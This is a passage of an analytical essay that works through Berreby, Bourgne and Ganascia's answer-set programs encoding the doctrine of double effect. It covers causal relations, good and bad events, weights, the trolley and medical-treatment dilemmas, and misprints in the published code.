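The 2018 rule has the opposite flaw, since it only requires the other preconditions to hold at some moment after the preventing event. If the workmen were on the track at time 1 and left at time 2, they would have been safe anyway, but the rule would conclude that the switch saved them. All of these cases are derived from the printed rules and do not appear in the papers. In the published dilemma, the workmen stay on the track and the track is sound, so the rule gives the right answer.

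### Four causal relations instead of two

The 2017 paper included no rules for priority or prevention. Its medical dilemma represents a cure as a separate event, so the program can trace the good effect as an ordinary consequence. In 2018, Berreby and colleagues again published rules for priority and prevention, in a version that allows multiple agents and plans with multiple actions. They also treat an omission as an event that occurs when an agent could perform an action but does not.

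The 2018 code is more compact. This rule, shortened here, replaces the separate rules for missing preconditions:

```
complete(S,E,T) :- { not holds(S,F,T) : prec(F,E) } 0.
```

The label `S` identifies the simulation and lets the program run several versions of a story side by side. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia explain in *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques* that the number after the braces is an upper limit. Here the limit is zero, so an event is complete when none of its preconditions fails to hold.

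The main change concerns the causal relations. The 2015 program had `consequence` and `prevents`. The 2018 program has four relations, which depend on what kind of event is at the end of the chain and whether it came about:

| | Automatic event | Someone's action or omission |
|---|---|---|
| It comes about | `causes` | `enables` |
| It does not come about | `prevents` | `excludes` |

The columns differ in who is responsible. Berreby and colleagues argue that people may be fully responsible for their own actions and the automatic events they cause, but cannot be fully causally responsible for what others choose, although the law may hold them responsible. If John harms Sam, he causes the harm. If he tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm.

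Enabling can matter morally even when the person enabled does nothing. If someone gives money to a charity that supplies medicines, and the charity fails to deliver them, the donor has enabled an omission. Berreby and colleagues say that the charity's culpability increases, while the donor's goodwill remains. The relation `excludes` covers events that make an action impossible. Such an event also excludes the omission, because nobody can refrain from something they could not have done.

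A chain can pass through automatic events, but the printed rules do not let it pass through another person's choice. If one event enables an action and the action causes a harm, the program derives no relation between the first event and the harm. Berreby and colleagues leave this open because philosophers of law disagree about it. Michael Moore, and H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, hold that merely enabling someone else to do evil is not causing it. John Gardner holds that complicity in another person's wrongdoing is a cause of that wrongdoing. One extra rule, simplified here, is enough to encode Gardner's view:

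```
causes(E,T1,U) :- enables(E,T1,Choice), causes(Choice,T2,U), T1<T2.
```

Here `Choice` is somebody's action or omission and `U` is the automatic event that results.

This choice would also affect the doctrine of double effect. Suppose the agent unlocks a gate to the bridge, and a stranger goes through it and pushes the onlooker. Under the 2015 definition of a consequence, the chain continues through the stranger's action, so the collision is a consequence of unlocking the gate. Under the 2018 rules, unlocking the gate enables the push, and the push causes the collision. A test for means based only on `causes` would not connect the agent to the collision, so the agent could avoid the doctrine's prohibition by getting someone else to push. Adding Gardner's rule would restore the connection. The example is not from the paper, but the relations follow from its rules.

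Separating choices from automatic events corrects a fault in the 2015 treatment of prevention, where hypothetical links could pass through actions. If a brake stops a train on `main(0)` before it reaches the switch, the 2015 rules would count both the workmen and the walker as saved, because somebody could have thrown the switch and sent the train onto the side track. The 2018 links pass only through automatic events. The brake then prevents the collision with the workmen and excludes the choice of throwing the switch, and the walker, who was never in danger, no longer counts as saved.

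The text and printed code of the 2018 paper differ on whether the push prevents the collision with the workmen. According to the text, if an event causes an automatic event that prevents a third event, the original event also prevents the third, so the push prevents the collision. But the printed rule that joins the links applies only to `causes` and `enables`, so under the code only the collision with the onlooker prevents the collision with the workmen. The difference matters for any moral rule that depends on what good the agent's own action did.

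### Checking the trace against other choices

The 2018 paper adds four checks that compare the actual run with other possible runs. The simulation labels let one answer set contain all these runs, so the program doesn't need the post-processing that Berreby and colleagues had wanted to avoid in 2015. To build the alternatives, the program reverses one choice at a time, keeping the agents' other actions where they are still possible and leaving any newly available action unperformed. It then reverses further choices in the resulting runs until it has covered every combination.

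The checks apply only where the program has already found a causal relation between a choice and an outcome. They are easiest to explain for an outcome that occurs.

| Check | What it tests | Example in which the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual validity | Would the outcome have failed to occur if only this choice had been different? | A state refuses a man asylum and he takes his own life. With asylum, he would not have done so. |
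| Cruciality | Was this choice the only way to bring about the outcome? | Only a man's doctor could have noticed his drug use and stopped it early. |
| Extrinsic necessity | Would the outcome have been unavoidable without this choice? | Someone picks up lost money. Otherwise another person would have taken it, and the owner would never have got it back. |
| Elicited necessity | Did this choice make the outcome unavoidable? | A cook lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can come in to turn it off. A fire starts. |

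One of the paper's stories shows how the checks can differ. Paul finds an injured driver, gives first aid, takes the driver to safety and calls for help. The driver recovers fully. If Paul does not call for help, the driver recovers only partly, but Paul can then provide muscle rehabilitation, and the driver still recovers fully.

Berreby and colleagues use the story to show the tree of runs and do not report the checks, but their results follow from the definitions. The call is counterfactually valid, because reversing it and changing nothing else leaves the driver with a partial recovery. It is not crucial, because rehabilitation would have worked too. Without the call, the full recovery was avoidable, but once Paul has called, no later choice in the story can prevent it.

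Berreby and colleagues expect validity, cruciality and elicited necessity to increase a person's responsibility, and extrinsic necessity to reduce it, but they do not treat these as fixed rules. For example, they think it would still be right to condemn a mob member who commits a murder, even if he can truthfully say that another member would have done it if he had not.

The validity check would reject the claim that throwing the switch saves the workmen when the track is broken. If the program reverses the decision to throw the switch, the train stops at the missing rail and the workmen still survive. The check would also reject the claim when the workmen leave the track before the train could arrive.

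Berreby and colleagues never mention double effect in their 2018 paper, and they leave an explicit treatment of intention to future work. They suggest that the paper's distinctions could help to refine consequentialist theories by settling which consequences of a choice are relevant. They come closest to the doctrine in the oven example, where they say that the cook's knowledge that the fire was unavoidable points heavily towards ill intention. Under the doctrine, this would not work as a general test of intention, because a person can foresee a harm with certainty and still not intend it.

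The four checks would not separate switch from push either. Suppose each dilemma offers one choice and nobody can intervene afterwards. The walker would have lived if the agent had left the switch alone, and the onlooker would have lived without the push. In both cases, the death could come about only through the agent's choice, and it was avoidable before that choice and unavoidable after it. The checks therefore give identical results, although the walker's death is a side effect and the onlooker's results from the means of rescue.

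To tell the two apart, the program would have to keep the agent's action but remove the collision that follows. The 2018 checks cannot do this because they reverse only actions and omissions, and a collision is an automatic event. Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test can, because it blocks the harm directly and leaves the action in place.

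## The double-effect conditions as rules

The trolley program's causal trace shows that the onlooker's death leads to the rescue of the five and that the walker's death does not, but nothing in the trace forbids the push. Berreby and colleagues put the moral judgement in a separate set of about a dozen rules. These rules sort events into good and bad, check the action and its causal chains against the conditions of the doctrine, and discard every answer set in which the agent does something impermissible.

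### Good and bad events

A programmer could simply state that a train crash is bad. Berreby and colleagues argue instead that a collision matters only because of what it does to the people involved, so they judge events by their effects. The programmer lists certain fluents as rights, such as being alive, and the program derives the rest:

```
undesirable(E) :- effect(E,neg(R)), right(R).
desirable(E)   :- effect(E,R), right(R).
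indifferent(E) :- not desirable(E), not undesirable(E).
```

An event is undesirable if it ends a right, desirable if it establishes one, and indifferent if it does neither. (The condition `right(R)` makes explicit the paper's convention that `R` always stands for a right.) Later programs add values and weights to this scheme.

The printed trolley facts include no list of rights, but the verdicts follow only if `alive(G)` is a right. Every collision with a group of people is then undesirable. Nothing in the dilemma brings anyone to life, so no event is desirable, and the only good an agent can do is prevent a collision.

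These rules use the effect facts and don't check which events occur. The collision with the workmen is therefore undesirable even in a run where it never happens, and it has to be for the program to count preventing it as a good effect. But the rules also don't check whether the victim still has the right that the event would take away. If a programmer deleted the fact that the onlooker is alive at the start, the collision with the onlooker would still be undesirable, and the program would still forbid pushing a corpse in front of the train to save five people. Berreby and colleagues report no such run, but the result follows from the printed rules.

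### The act in itself

The rule for the first condition has a double negative:

```
impermissible(A) :- not desirable(A), not indifferent(A).
```

An action fails if it is neither desirable nor indifferent. Throwing the switch moves a train, and pushing moves a person. Neither effect fact includes a right, so both actions are indifferent and pass. Stealing would end the owner's right to property, so it would fail.

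An action can also end one right and establish another. For example, an amputation might end a patient's right to an intact body and restore the right to health. The amputation is then both undesirable and desirable, and because it is desirable, the rule does not apply. The printed code therefore allows an act with one bad feature to pass the first condition as long as it also has a good one.

### Means and intention

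Berreby and colleagues merge the second and third conditions, so one family of rules covers both. An agent who is glad that an enemy will die on the side track therefore satisfies the rules, because the program cannot represent that gladness.

The family has four members. An action can do harm by causing a bad event or by preventing a good one, and the benefit can likewise be a good event that comes about or a bad one that does not. With the conditions in a different order from the paper's, which does not affect the result, the rules are:

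```
% cause-cause
impermissible(A,T) :- occurs(A,T), undesirable(E1), desirable(E2),
                      consequence(A,E1), consequence(E1,E2).
% cause-prevent
impermissible(A,T) :- occurs(A,T), undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2),
                      consequence(A,E1), prevents(E1,E2).
% prevent-prevent
impermissible(A,T) :- occurs(A,T), desirable(E1), undesirable(E2),
                      prevents(A,E1), prevents(E1,E2).
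% prevent-cause
impermissible(A,T) :- occurs(A,T), desirable(E1), desirable(E2),
                      prevents(A,E1), consequence(E1,E2).
```

The program uses the cause-prevent rule to derive that the push is impermissible, because the push causes an undesirable collision with the onlooker, which prevents the undesirable collision with the workmen. Throwing the switch causes an undesirable collision with the walker, but that collision prevents nothing bad and leads to nothing good, so none of the four rules applies.

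The prevent-prevent and prevent-cause rules cannot apply in any dilemma because their conditions contradict each other. Both require the action to prevent `E1`, and the program derives a prevention only if the prevented event never occurs. Both also require `E1` to prevent or cause something else, which it can do only if it occurs. Berreby and colleagues do not mention this contradiction, which follows from their definitions of `consequence` and `prevents`.

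Dropping the requirement that `E1` occurs would not fix these rules. The prevent-cause rule would then describe an agent who blocks a good event that would have led to another good event, so the agent would lose both goods and gain nothing from the harm. The rules make sense only if the absence of `E1` brings about the benefit, but `consequence` and `prevents` relate events, not their absences.

This leaves a gap in the encoded doctrine. A doctor might hide the only dose of a drug so that a patient dies and the patient's organs can save five others. If the programmer makes the illness a precondition of the death and lets a cure preempt it, the trace contains no chain from hiding the drug to the death, so no rule applies and the program permits the act. If the programmer also lists the absence of the drug as a precondition of the death, the trace shows that hiding the drug causes the death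 and that the death makes the transplants possible, so the cause-cause rule forbids the act. This example is not in the paper, but both verdicts follow from its rules.

Another problem comes from a rule that Berreby and colleagues added for convenience, which makes every event that occurs a consequence of itself. Suppose an agent lights a fuse, and the blast kills a passer-by and frees five trapped miners, whose freedom is a right. The blast is both undesirable and desirable, so it can be both `E1` and `E2` in the cause-cause rule. The program then treats the blast as a means to itself and forbids lighting the fuse, although the death does nothing to free the miners. If the programmer instead writes two events that each follow directly from the fuse, a shock wave that kills and a rockfall that opens the tunnel, the same rule does not forbid lighting it. The amputation passes the first condition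 but then fails in the same way as the single blast, because it counts as a means to its own good effect. These verdicts also come from working through the printed code and not from the paper.

### Proportionality

In the 2015 program, the weight of a collision is the number of people in the group that the train hits. The rule for the fourth condition, reordered in the same way, compares two weights:

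```
impermissible(A,T) :- occurs(A,T), undesirable(E1), desirable(E2),
                      consequence(A,E1), consequence(A,E2),
                      weight(E1,N1), weight(E2,N2), N1>N2.
```

An action is impermissible if it causes both a good event and a bad event, and the bad event involves more people. An action passes this condition if both events involve the same number of people, which is consistent with the requirement that the good be at least equivalent to the bad.

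This rule cannot apply to the trolley dilemma, which has no desirable events. Berreby and colleagues say that the program needs three more versions to cover the combinations of causing and preventing, but they do not print them. If the missing versions follow the pattern of the means rules, the one for the trolley is:

```
impermissible(A,T) :- occurs(A,T), undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2),
                      consequence(A,E1), prevents(A,E2),
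                      weight(E1,N1), weight(E2,N2), N1>N2.
```

Throwing the switch causes a collision of weight 1 and prevents one of weight 5, so it passes. Berreby and colleagues report that throwing it becomes impermissible when they swap the numbers of people on the two tracks, as this version would predict.

The push also passes, but only because the collision with the onlooker, and not the push itself, prevents the other collision, so the rule has nothing to compare. This is harmless here because the means rule forbids the push anyway. It would matter if a harmless event prevented the collision. Suppose an agent releases a heavy gate, which drops and stops the train before it hits one workman, but the release also starts a rockfall that kills five people. The falling gate prevents the collision and the agent's action does not, so the reconstructed rule never compares the five deaths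 with the one life saved. The rockfall is not a means either, so the program permits the release.

Comparing events in pairs causes further errors. If an action caused two collisions that killed three people each and prevented one that would have killed five, each comparison would be three deaths against five, so the action would pass even though it killed six people and saved five. Conversely, an action would fail if it caused one collision that killed three people and prevented two that would have killed two each, because three is more than two, even though it saved four people in total.

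The verdict can even depend on how the programmer groups people. Suppose two people are together on the side track. If the five workmen are listed as one group, the comparison is two against five, and the agent may throw the switch. If they are listed as five groups of one, each comparison is two against one, and throwing the switch is impermissible. These cases all follow from the form of the comparison, but Berreby and colleagues discuss none of them.

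### From verdicts to a choice

Two more rules turn the verdicts into a decision:

```
1 { occurs(push(onlooker,main(2)),T), occurs(switch,T) } 1 :- T=0.
:- occurs(A,T), impermissible(A,T).
```

The choice rule produces two candidate answer sets, one for each action, and the program applies the conditions in both.

| Condition | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | Passes: it ends no right | Passes: it ends no right |
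| Means and intention | Passes: the walker's death contributes nothing | Fails: the collision with the onlooker prevents the one with the five |
| Proportionality | Passes: one death against five | Passes: nothing to compare |

The constraint eliminates the push, and the switch is the only answer set left.

The doctrine permits throwing the switch, but the choice rule requires the agent to act. If the first `1` were a `0`, the agent could also do nothing, and the program would return a second answer set in which the five workmen die. The missing option matters more when the numbers of people on the tracks are swapped. The switch then fails the proportionality condition and the push still fails the means condition, so the constraint removes both candidates and the program returns no answer set. Berreby and colleagues note that their method can leave no model, but do not connect this to the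 missing option of inaction.

The constraint also appears to contain a misprint. The rule for the first condition derives `impermissible(A)`, without a time argument, but the constraint uses `impermissible(A,T)`. ASP treats these as unrelated predicates, so a verdict under the first condition never triggers the constraint.

The means rules conceal most of the effects of this error. Suppose someone steals a boat and thereby rescues a swimmer, whose safety is a right. The theft is undesirable, counts as its own consequence, and leads to a desirable event, so the cause-cause rule forbids it, and this prohibition includes the time. If the theft leads to nothing desirable, only the first condition applies, and the constraint ignores that condition's result. As printed, the program therefore discards the theft that saves the swimmer but keeps the one that does no good. Berreby and colleagues probably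 ran different code, since their published output contains the atom `permissible(switch,0)`, and the paper prints no rule that could produce it.

Even with the misprint corrected, the rules would permit some pointless harm. If the programmer removes the five workmen from the main track, neither action prevents anything bad. Pushing the onlooker to their death and sending the train into the walker then both pass every condition. Neither action is bad in itself, and the rules for means and proportionality apply only to actions with both a good and a bad effect. The solver would return two answer sets, each containing one death that benefits nobody.

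### The 2017 version

In 2017 Berreby and colleagues rewrote the conditions for a program that simulates all the available actions side by side. It needs no choice rule or constraint, because one answer set contains a verdict on every action. With the conditions reordered again, the rules are:

```
imp(dde1,A) :- bad(A,X,M), act(A).
imp(dde2,A) :- bad(E1,X1,M1), good(E2,X2,M2),
               cons(S,A,T,E1), cons(S,E1,T2,E2), act(A).
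imp(dde3,A) :- imp(benefitsCosts,A).
per(dde,A)  :- not imp(dde1,A), not imp(dde2,A), not imp(dde3,A), act(A).
```

Here `imp` and `per` stand for impermissible and permissible, `cons` for consequence, and `S` for the simulation. The labels have become more specific. `bad(E,X,M)` means that event `E` is bad for the people `X` with respect to `M`, a right or a value. Since each violation has its own name, the output also shows which condition an action failed.

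The condition on the nature of the act, `dde1`, is now stricter because any bad feature makes an action bad in itself, whatever good features it has. The amputation now fails this condition directly, whereas in 2015 it failed only because it counted as a means to itself. An event is also no longer its own consequence, so lighting the fuse that kills the passer-by and frees the miners does not violate `dde2`.

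Only the cause-cause rule remains of the four means rules, as `dde2`. It has no relation for prevention, so it cannot handle the trolley case. With the events from the 2015 paper, the collision would be a bad event that leads to no good event, so `dde2` would not rule out the push.

For proportionality, `dde3` refers to a separate principle, which adds up the good and bad consequences of an action and forbids it if the total is negative. Using totals avoids the errors of comparing pairs of consequences. It also forbids actions that only do harm, although Berreby and colleagues remark in the same paper that the doctrine does not cover such actions and needs another principle alongside it. However, the total includes only events that occur. In the trolley dilemma, it would include the death on the track but not the five lives saved, so a working `dde3` would forbid the switch as well as the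 push.

As printed, `dde3` does not work because it refers to `benefitsCosts`, while the rule that defines the principle uses the name `benCosts`. The program can never derive `imp(benefitsCosts,A)`, so no action can fail on proportionality. The paper's results show that this is a misprint. In the medical dilemma, a doctor chooses between three experimental treatments for 100 patients, and the third involves transplanting organs from patients the treatment has killed. The last column gives the verdicts of the printed rules, worked out by hand.

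| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Does a death lead to a cure? | Published verdict | Verdict of the printed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | No | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | No | Permissible | Permissible |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | Yes, in 30 cases | Impermissible | Impermissible |

Alpha is not bad in itself and uses no death as a means, so only its total of -5 can count against it. The published verdict must come from code in which the two names match. Gamma has the best total, +20, and fails only `dde2`.

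### The French journal version

Berreby and colleagues' French version, a 2018 journal article, restores prevention. It has two means rules, cause-cause and cause-prevent, and omits the two that could never apply. Harm done by preventing a good event still counts towards the total, but no rule identifies it as a means. Only actions, not automatic events, count as causing themselves, so the total can include an action's own direct effects without bringing back the problem with the blast.

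This version also includes a rule under which an action prevents whatever its consequences prevent. The push therefore prevents the collision with the workmen, and releasing the gate prevents the collision with the one workman. If the total worked, the program would weigh the one life saved against the five deaths in the rockfall and forbid the release.

Berreby and colleagues test the new rules on a trolley dilemma with two people on the side track instead of one. The push now kills fewer people than the switch, so act utilitarianism, which selects the action with the best total, permits only the push. The doctrine permits only the switch. A principle that requires only a positive total permits both, and a ban on killing permits neither. Berreby and colleagues note that, of the theories they modelled, only the doctrine gives the verdict its defenders find intuitive.

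The rule for the fourth condition still contains the misprint `benefitsCosts`, although the principle is now called `benC`. As printed, the rules would again permit Alpha, which the published table again lists as impermissible. Alpha is then also a counterexample to the paper's general claim that any action the doctrine permits has a non-negative total, though the claim holds if the names match.

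The rules for calculating totals use a predicate `t_Weight` with three arguments, but the rule printed for the examples supplies `t_weight` with two. ASP is case-sensitive, so the rules would match no weights, every total would be zero, and the program would report no error. Correcting the name would not be enough, because the number of arguments would still differ. Neither mistake changes the trolley verdicts, since the cause-prevent rule forbids the push without using weights.

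### The means rule in ACE

In the slides of his 2023 talk, Bourgne gives the means rule in the form it takes in ACE, which Sarmiento and Bourgne (2022) call the logical continuation of the earlier programs. With a missing bracket restored, it reads:

```
imp(dde2,AcOcc) :- causes(AcOcc,BEvOcc), bad(BEvOcc),
                   causes(BEvOcc,GEvOcc), good(GEvOcc).
```

The rule forbids an action that causes a bad event which in turn causes a good one. It keeps the name `dde2` and the structure of the 2017 rule, but its variables stand for occurrences, each an event paired with a time. The push at time 0, for instance, is `o(push,0)`. A label can therefore depend on the circumstances of an event. A programmer could label a collision bad only if the person is alive at that moment, and pushing a corpse in front of the train would no longer count as using a harm.

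The slide shows only the cause-cause rule. On its own, this rule would permit the push in the 2015 simulation, where the rescue consists of a collision not occurring. Bourgne's sketch of the push case avoids this problem by treating the rescue as an event, `save(5)`, which the killing causes. For the rule to forbid the push in the simulation, a programmer would have to add that event and write the facts that make it follow from the onlooker's death.

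## How events are marked good or bad

The means rule of the 2017 program searches for a bad event that leads to a good one, so its verdicts depend on which events are marked good or bad. The 2015 program derived these marks from a list of rights. In the 2017 program, Berreby and colleagues marked events in a separate part of the code, which a programmer can replace without changing the simulation, the causal rules or the ethical principles. They wrote one version based on values and another based on rights, and applied both to the dilemma of the three experimental treatments. Switching from values to rights changes the doctrine's verdict on one treatment, even though every patient's outcome stays the same.

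### Four replaceable models

The 2017 design has four parts, which Berreby and colleagues call models.

| Model | What a person writes | What the program derives |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The initial situation, the effect and precondition facts, and the actions to simulate | Which events occur and which fluents hold at each time |
| Causation | Nothing further | The causal trace |
| The Good | The values or rights, their weights, and which events display a value | Which events are good or bad, and by how much |
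| The Right | Extra facts for some principles, such as the aim of an action | Which actions each principle permits |

The terms "Good" and "Right" come from moral philosophy. A theory of the Good specifies what is worth bringing about, such as happiness or respect for rights, and a theory of the Right specifies what people may do. Consequentialists derive the Right from the Good. Deontologists hold that an act can be wrong because of the kind of act it is, even if it does the most good.

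The program's double-effect principle needs a model of the Good because its rules refer to good and bad events. The rule for a flat ban on killing only searches the causal trace for a `kill` event, so it works without such a model.

If a programmer replaces one model and keeps the other three, any change in the verdicts must come from the replacement. The 2017 paper treats only the general rules of the simulation as fixed. In a 2018 article in French, Berreby and colleagues suggest that an outside planning tool could replace even those rules, and that a Bayesian procedure could trace causes.

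Running the models one after another is also faster than running them as a single program. It cut the time for the medical dilemma from 14 seconds to 1.8 seconds, and for the trolley dilemma from 1.7 seconds to 0.12 seconds. The later ACE framework, as Sarmiento and Bourgne present it, replaces the last two models with a single ethical model.

### Good by values, good by rights

The rules for values are short. With their conditions in a different order, which does not affect the result, they are:

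```
good(E,X,M) :- value(M), effect(E,displays(M)), effect(E,involves(X)).
bad(E,X,M)  :- value(M), effect(E,neg(displays(M))), effect(E,involves(X)).
```

An event `E` is good for `X` people with respect to the value `M` if it involves them and displays that value. It is bad if it displays the opposite of that value, and otherwise it is neutral. For example, breaking somebody's leg is neutral if honesty is the only value listed.

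The rules for rights, reordered in the same way, leave no such middle ground:

```
bad(E,X,M)  :- right(M), effect(E,neg(M)), effect(E,involves(X)).
good(E,X,M) :- right(M), not effect(E,neg(M)), effect(E,involves(X)).
```

An event that involves people is bad if it violates the right `M` and good if it does not. Berreby and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, following what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", in which the good to maximise is rights not being violated.

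The `not` in the last rule is negation as failure, so an event that involves people is good unless the program contains a hand-written fact that it violates the right. Forgetting a fact therefore causes a more serious error here. If a programmer records that a poisoning involves five people but forgets to label it, the poisoning is neutral under the rules for values but good for five people under the rules for rights.

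### Weights

To compare good and bad events, the program needs numbers. The formula multiplies three of them and then adds up the results:

```
contribution = people x weight of the group x weight of the value or right
event        = good contributions - bad contributions
action       = sum over all the events it causes
```

Suppose an event violates the right to life of four children. If the programmer gives children a weight of 2 and the right to life a weight of 3, the event's bad contribution is 4 × 2 × 3 = 24.

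Berreby and colleagues say that assigning weights is nontrivial and offer their method as an introduction to the many ways of doing it. They suggest that saving children may matter more than saving adults, and that respecting the right to life may matter more than respecting the right to property. They also say that the weights may come from preferences, with the preferred value or right receiving the larger number. But a preference does not determine how much larger that number should be. Preferring life to property is consistent with weights of 2 and 1 and with weights of 1,000 and 1, and these can give totals with opposite signs when an action saves one life and destroys ten people's property.

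In the double-effect rules, weights affect only proportionality. The other rules take into account whether an event is bad, but not how bad it is. The paper contains no such case, but suppose the programmer lists two values, life with a weight of 1,000 and politeness with a weight of 1. A passer-by shouts rudely at a pedestrian, who stops just before stepping in front of a car. The shout involves a person and displays the opposite of politeness, so the printed rules mark it as bad in itself, and the doctrine forbids it whatever the weights.

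### The three treatments

Each of the doctor's three treatments cures some of the 100 patients, kills others and leaves the rest ill. Gamma cures 50, but 30 of them recover only because they also receive organs from the 30 patients it kills.

In the version based on values, the doctor believes that the Good consists in being helpful. Curing a patient displays helpfulness, killing one displays its opposite, and leaving one unchanged displays neither. Helpfulness has a weight of 1, as does every patient. The version based on rights instead uses a right to life, which killing violates.

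| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Total by values | Total by rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 + 65 − 20 = 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 30 − 25 = 5 | 30 + 45 − 25 = 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 | 50 + 20 − 30 = 40 |

The totals by values match the net gains in lives that Berreby and colleagues give. They give no totals for the rights version, so the last column is calculated from their rules. That column reverses the order of the treatments because a patient whose condition does not change is involved in an event that violates no right, and so counts as a good result.

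The next table combines the two sets of published verdicts and lists the treatments that each principle permits.

| Principle | Permitted by values | Permitted by rights |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | All three | All three |
| Choose the least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits must at least equal costs | Beta, Gamma | All three |
| Act utilitarianism: choose the highest total | Gamma | Alpha |
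| Rule utilitarianism: the general rule must not do net harm | All three | All three |
| Code of conduct: no killing | None | None |
| Kant's ban on using people merely as means | None | None |
| Doctrine of double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

Only four of the 24 verdicts differ between the versions, and all four depend on the totals. Rule utilitarianism permits Alpha even when it is judged by values, despite its total of −5, because the program treats all three treatments as instances of one rule, "uncertain cures", and their combined total is 20.

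Under double effect, none of the treatments is bad in itself, because giving a medicine neither displays unhelpfulness nor violates a right. Alpha and Beta don't use death as a means, so their verdicts depend only on proportionality. Alpha fails when events are marked by values (−5) but passes when they are marked by rights (60), while Beta passes in both versions. The published verdicts follow only if a misprinted name in the proportionality rule is corrected. Gamma passes on proportionality in both versions but fails the means rule, because the deaths, which are bad, lead to the later cures, which are good.

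### The line that condemns Gamma

Four effect facts, lightly rearranged here, describe what Gamma does:

```
effect(give(gamma), posImpact(20,group(gamma))).
effect(give(gamma), noImpact(20,group(gamma))).
effect(give(gamma), negImpact(30,group(gamma))).
effect(kill(N,group(gamma)), posImpact(N,group(gamma))) :- people(N).
```

The fluents `posImpact`, `negImpact` and `noImpact` are preconditions of the automatic events that cure patients, kill them or leave them unchanged. The doctor gives the treatment at time 0. At time 1, 20 patients recover, 30 die and 20 stay as they were. The fourth fact assigns the killing of 30 patients a positive impact on 30 others, who recover at time 2. This fact alone represents the transplants, because the program does not model organs or surgery.

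Now suppose the programmer replaces the fourth line with this one:

```
effect(give(gamma), posImpact(30,group(gamma))).
```

All 50 cures are now direct effects of the treatment. The same numbers of patients recover, die and stay ill, and Gamma's totals are still 20 by values and 40 by rights. But the causal trace no longer leads from a death to a cure, so the means rule does not apply. The doctrine therefore permits Gamma in both versions. Berreby and colleagues do not report this run, but the verdict follows from their printed rules once the misprint is corrected.

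The original line still describes the story better. Without the transplants, Gamma would cure 20 patients and kill 30, so anyone justifying it by its benefits would have to count cures that depend on the deaths. The replacement line describes a different treatment with the same results. The program cannot detect the error if a programmer uses the replacement line for the original treatment.

Deleting the fourth line without replacing it makes Gamma kill 30 patients and cure only 20. By values, its total is −10, and the doctrine forbids it as disproportionate. By rights, its total is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10, and the doctrine permits it. In the story, the 30 patients who needed organs would die without a transplant, but no fact in the program records this, so their deaths are not counted. These results, too, come from working through the printed rules.

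### Problems with the rights version

For 100 patients who each die, recover or stay ill, marking events by rights always gives a total of 100 minus twice the number of deaths, however many patients recover. A pill that killed 10 patients and did nothing for the other 90 would score 80, higher than any of the three treatments. Double effect would permit it, and act utilitarianism would select it. Marking events by values would give the pill −10, and both double effect and the ban on purely harmful actions would reject it. Berreby and colleagues do not discuss this pill or the cases in the rest of this part, but they all follow from their rules.

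The program counts the unchanged patients because of one effect fact, that an event leaving people unchanged "involves" them. If the programmer deleted this fact, the rights-based totals would become −5, 5 and 20, the same as the value-based totals, and the doctrine would forbid Alpha again. In the rights version, the fact therefore determines whether 65 people who are still ill can outweigh 20 deaths, even though it looks like part of the neutral description of the case.

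Listing more rights can make a killing count as neutral or even good. Berreby and colleagues point out that an event can be bad in relation to one right and good in relation to another. If the programmer adds a right to property with a weight of 1, killing 20 patients has a weight of −20 + 20 = 0, because it violates their right to life but not their right to property. If the programmer adds a third right that killing does not violate, also with a weight of 1, the same 20 deaths have a weight of +20. To keep a killing negative, the programmer would have to give the right to life more weight than all the other rights together.

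The means rule also fails. Suppose the programmer records that the deaths from Alpha lead to a funeral with 50 mourners. The funeral counts as good because it involves people and doesn't violate anyone's right to life. The program would then forbid Alpha for using the deaths, which are bad, as a means to the funeral. The version based on values avoids this because nothing marks the funeral as helpful.

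### The revised rules of 2018

In the French article, Berreby and colleagues write that not violating a right is insufficient for an event to be good. An event must now restore a condition that the right protects, as a treatment restores health. Preventing a bad event also counts as good. A right now has three parts, its name, its holder and the fluent that it protects. With the conditions reordered again, the rules are:

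```
right(life,X,alive(X)) :- group(X).

bad(E,X,M)  :- right(M,X,F), effect(E,neg(F)).
bad(E,X,M)  :- right(M,X,neg(F)), effect(E,F).
good(E,X,M) :- right(M,X,F), effect(E,F).
```

This scheme is close to the 2015 one for desirable and undesirable events. Here `X` names a person or group, whereas in 2017 it was only a number of people. The rules can therefore mark a kidney transplant as good for the recipient's right to health and bad for the donor's. The 2017 rules could not distinguish the recipient from the donor because they attached a violation to everyone the event involved.

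The article uses rights for the trolley dilemma and values for the medical one. Applying the new rights rules to the treatments gives results that are not in the article and that depend on which rights are listed. With only the right to life, curing somebody is not good, because it ends an illness and brings nobody to life. The totals are −20, −25 and −30, and the doctrine of double effect permits none of the treatments. If the programmer adds a right not to be sick, with the same weight, the totals return to −5, 5 and 20, and the doctrine permits only Beta.

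The new version also allows different weights for doing good and doing harm, because many people consider it worse to do harm than to fail to do good. The medical example sets both to 1, so one cure fully compensates for one death. Beta cures 30 patients and kills 25, so it passes only if a death weighs no more than 30/25 = 1.2 times as much as a cure. If harm had a weight of 2, Beta's total would be 30 − 50 = −20, and double effect would permit no treatment. The doctrine's defenders would have to decide how much worse it is to kill a patient than to leave one ill, because the doctrine doesn't include a ratio.

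Berreby and colleagues also test adding a second value, respect for the dead, which transplants violate. By their formula, this lowers Gamma's total from 20 to −10. Act utilitarianism now selects Beta. Rule utilitarianism, which had permitted Beta and Gamma, now permits neither, because in this version the two share a rule and their combined total has fallen from 25 to −5. The verdict on Beta therefore changes under both principles, although only Gamma violates the new value. The double-effect verdicts stay the same because the means rule already forbade Gamma.

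The printed code for this test declares the value as `respectTDead`, but the rule for transplants refers to `respectDead`. If the code were run as printed, the transplants would violate no declared value and the totals would not change, so the published results must come from code with matching names.

### Does the burden move to the program?

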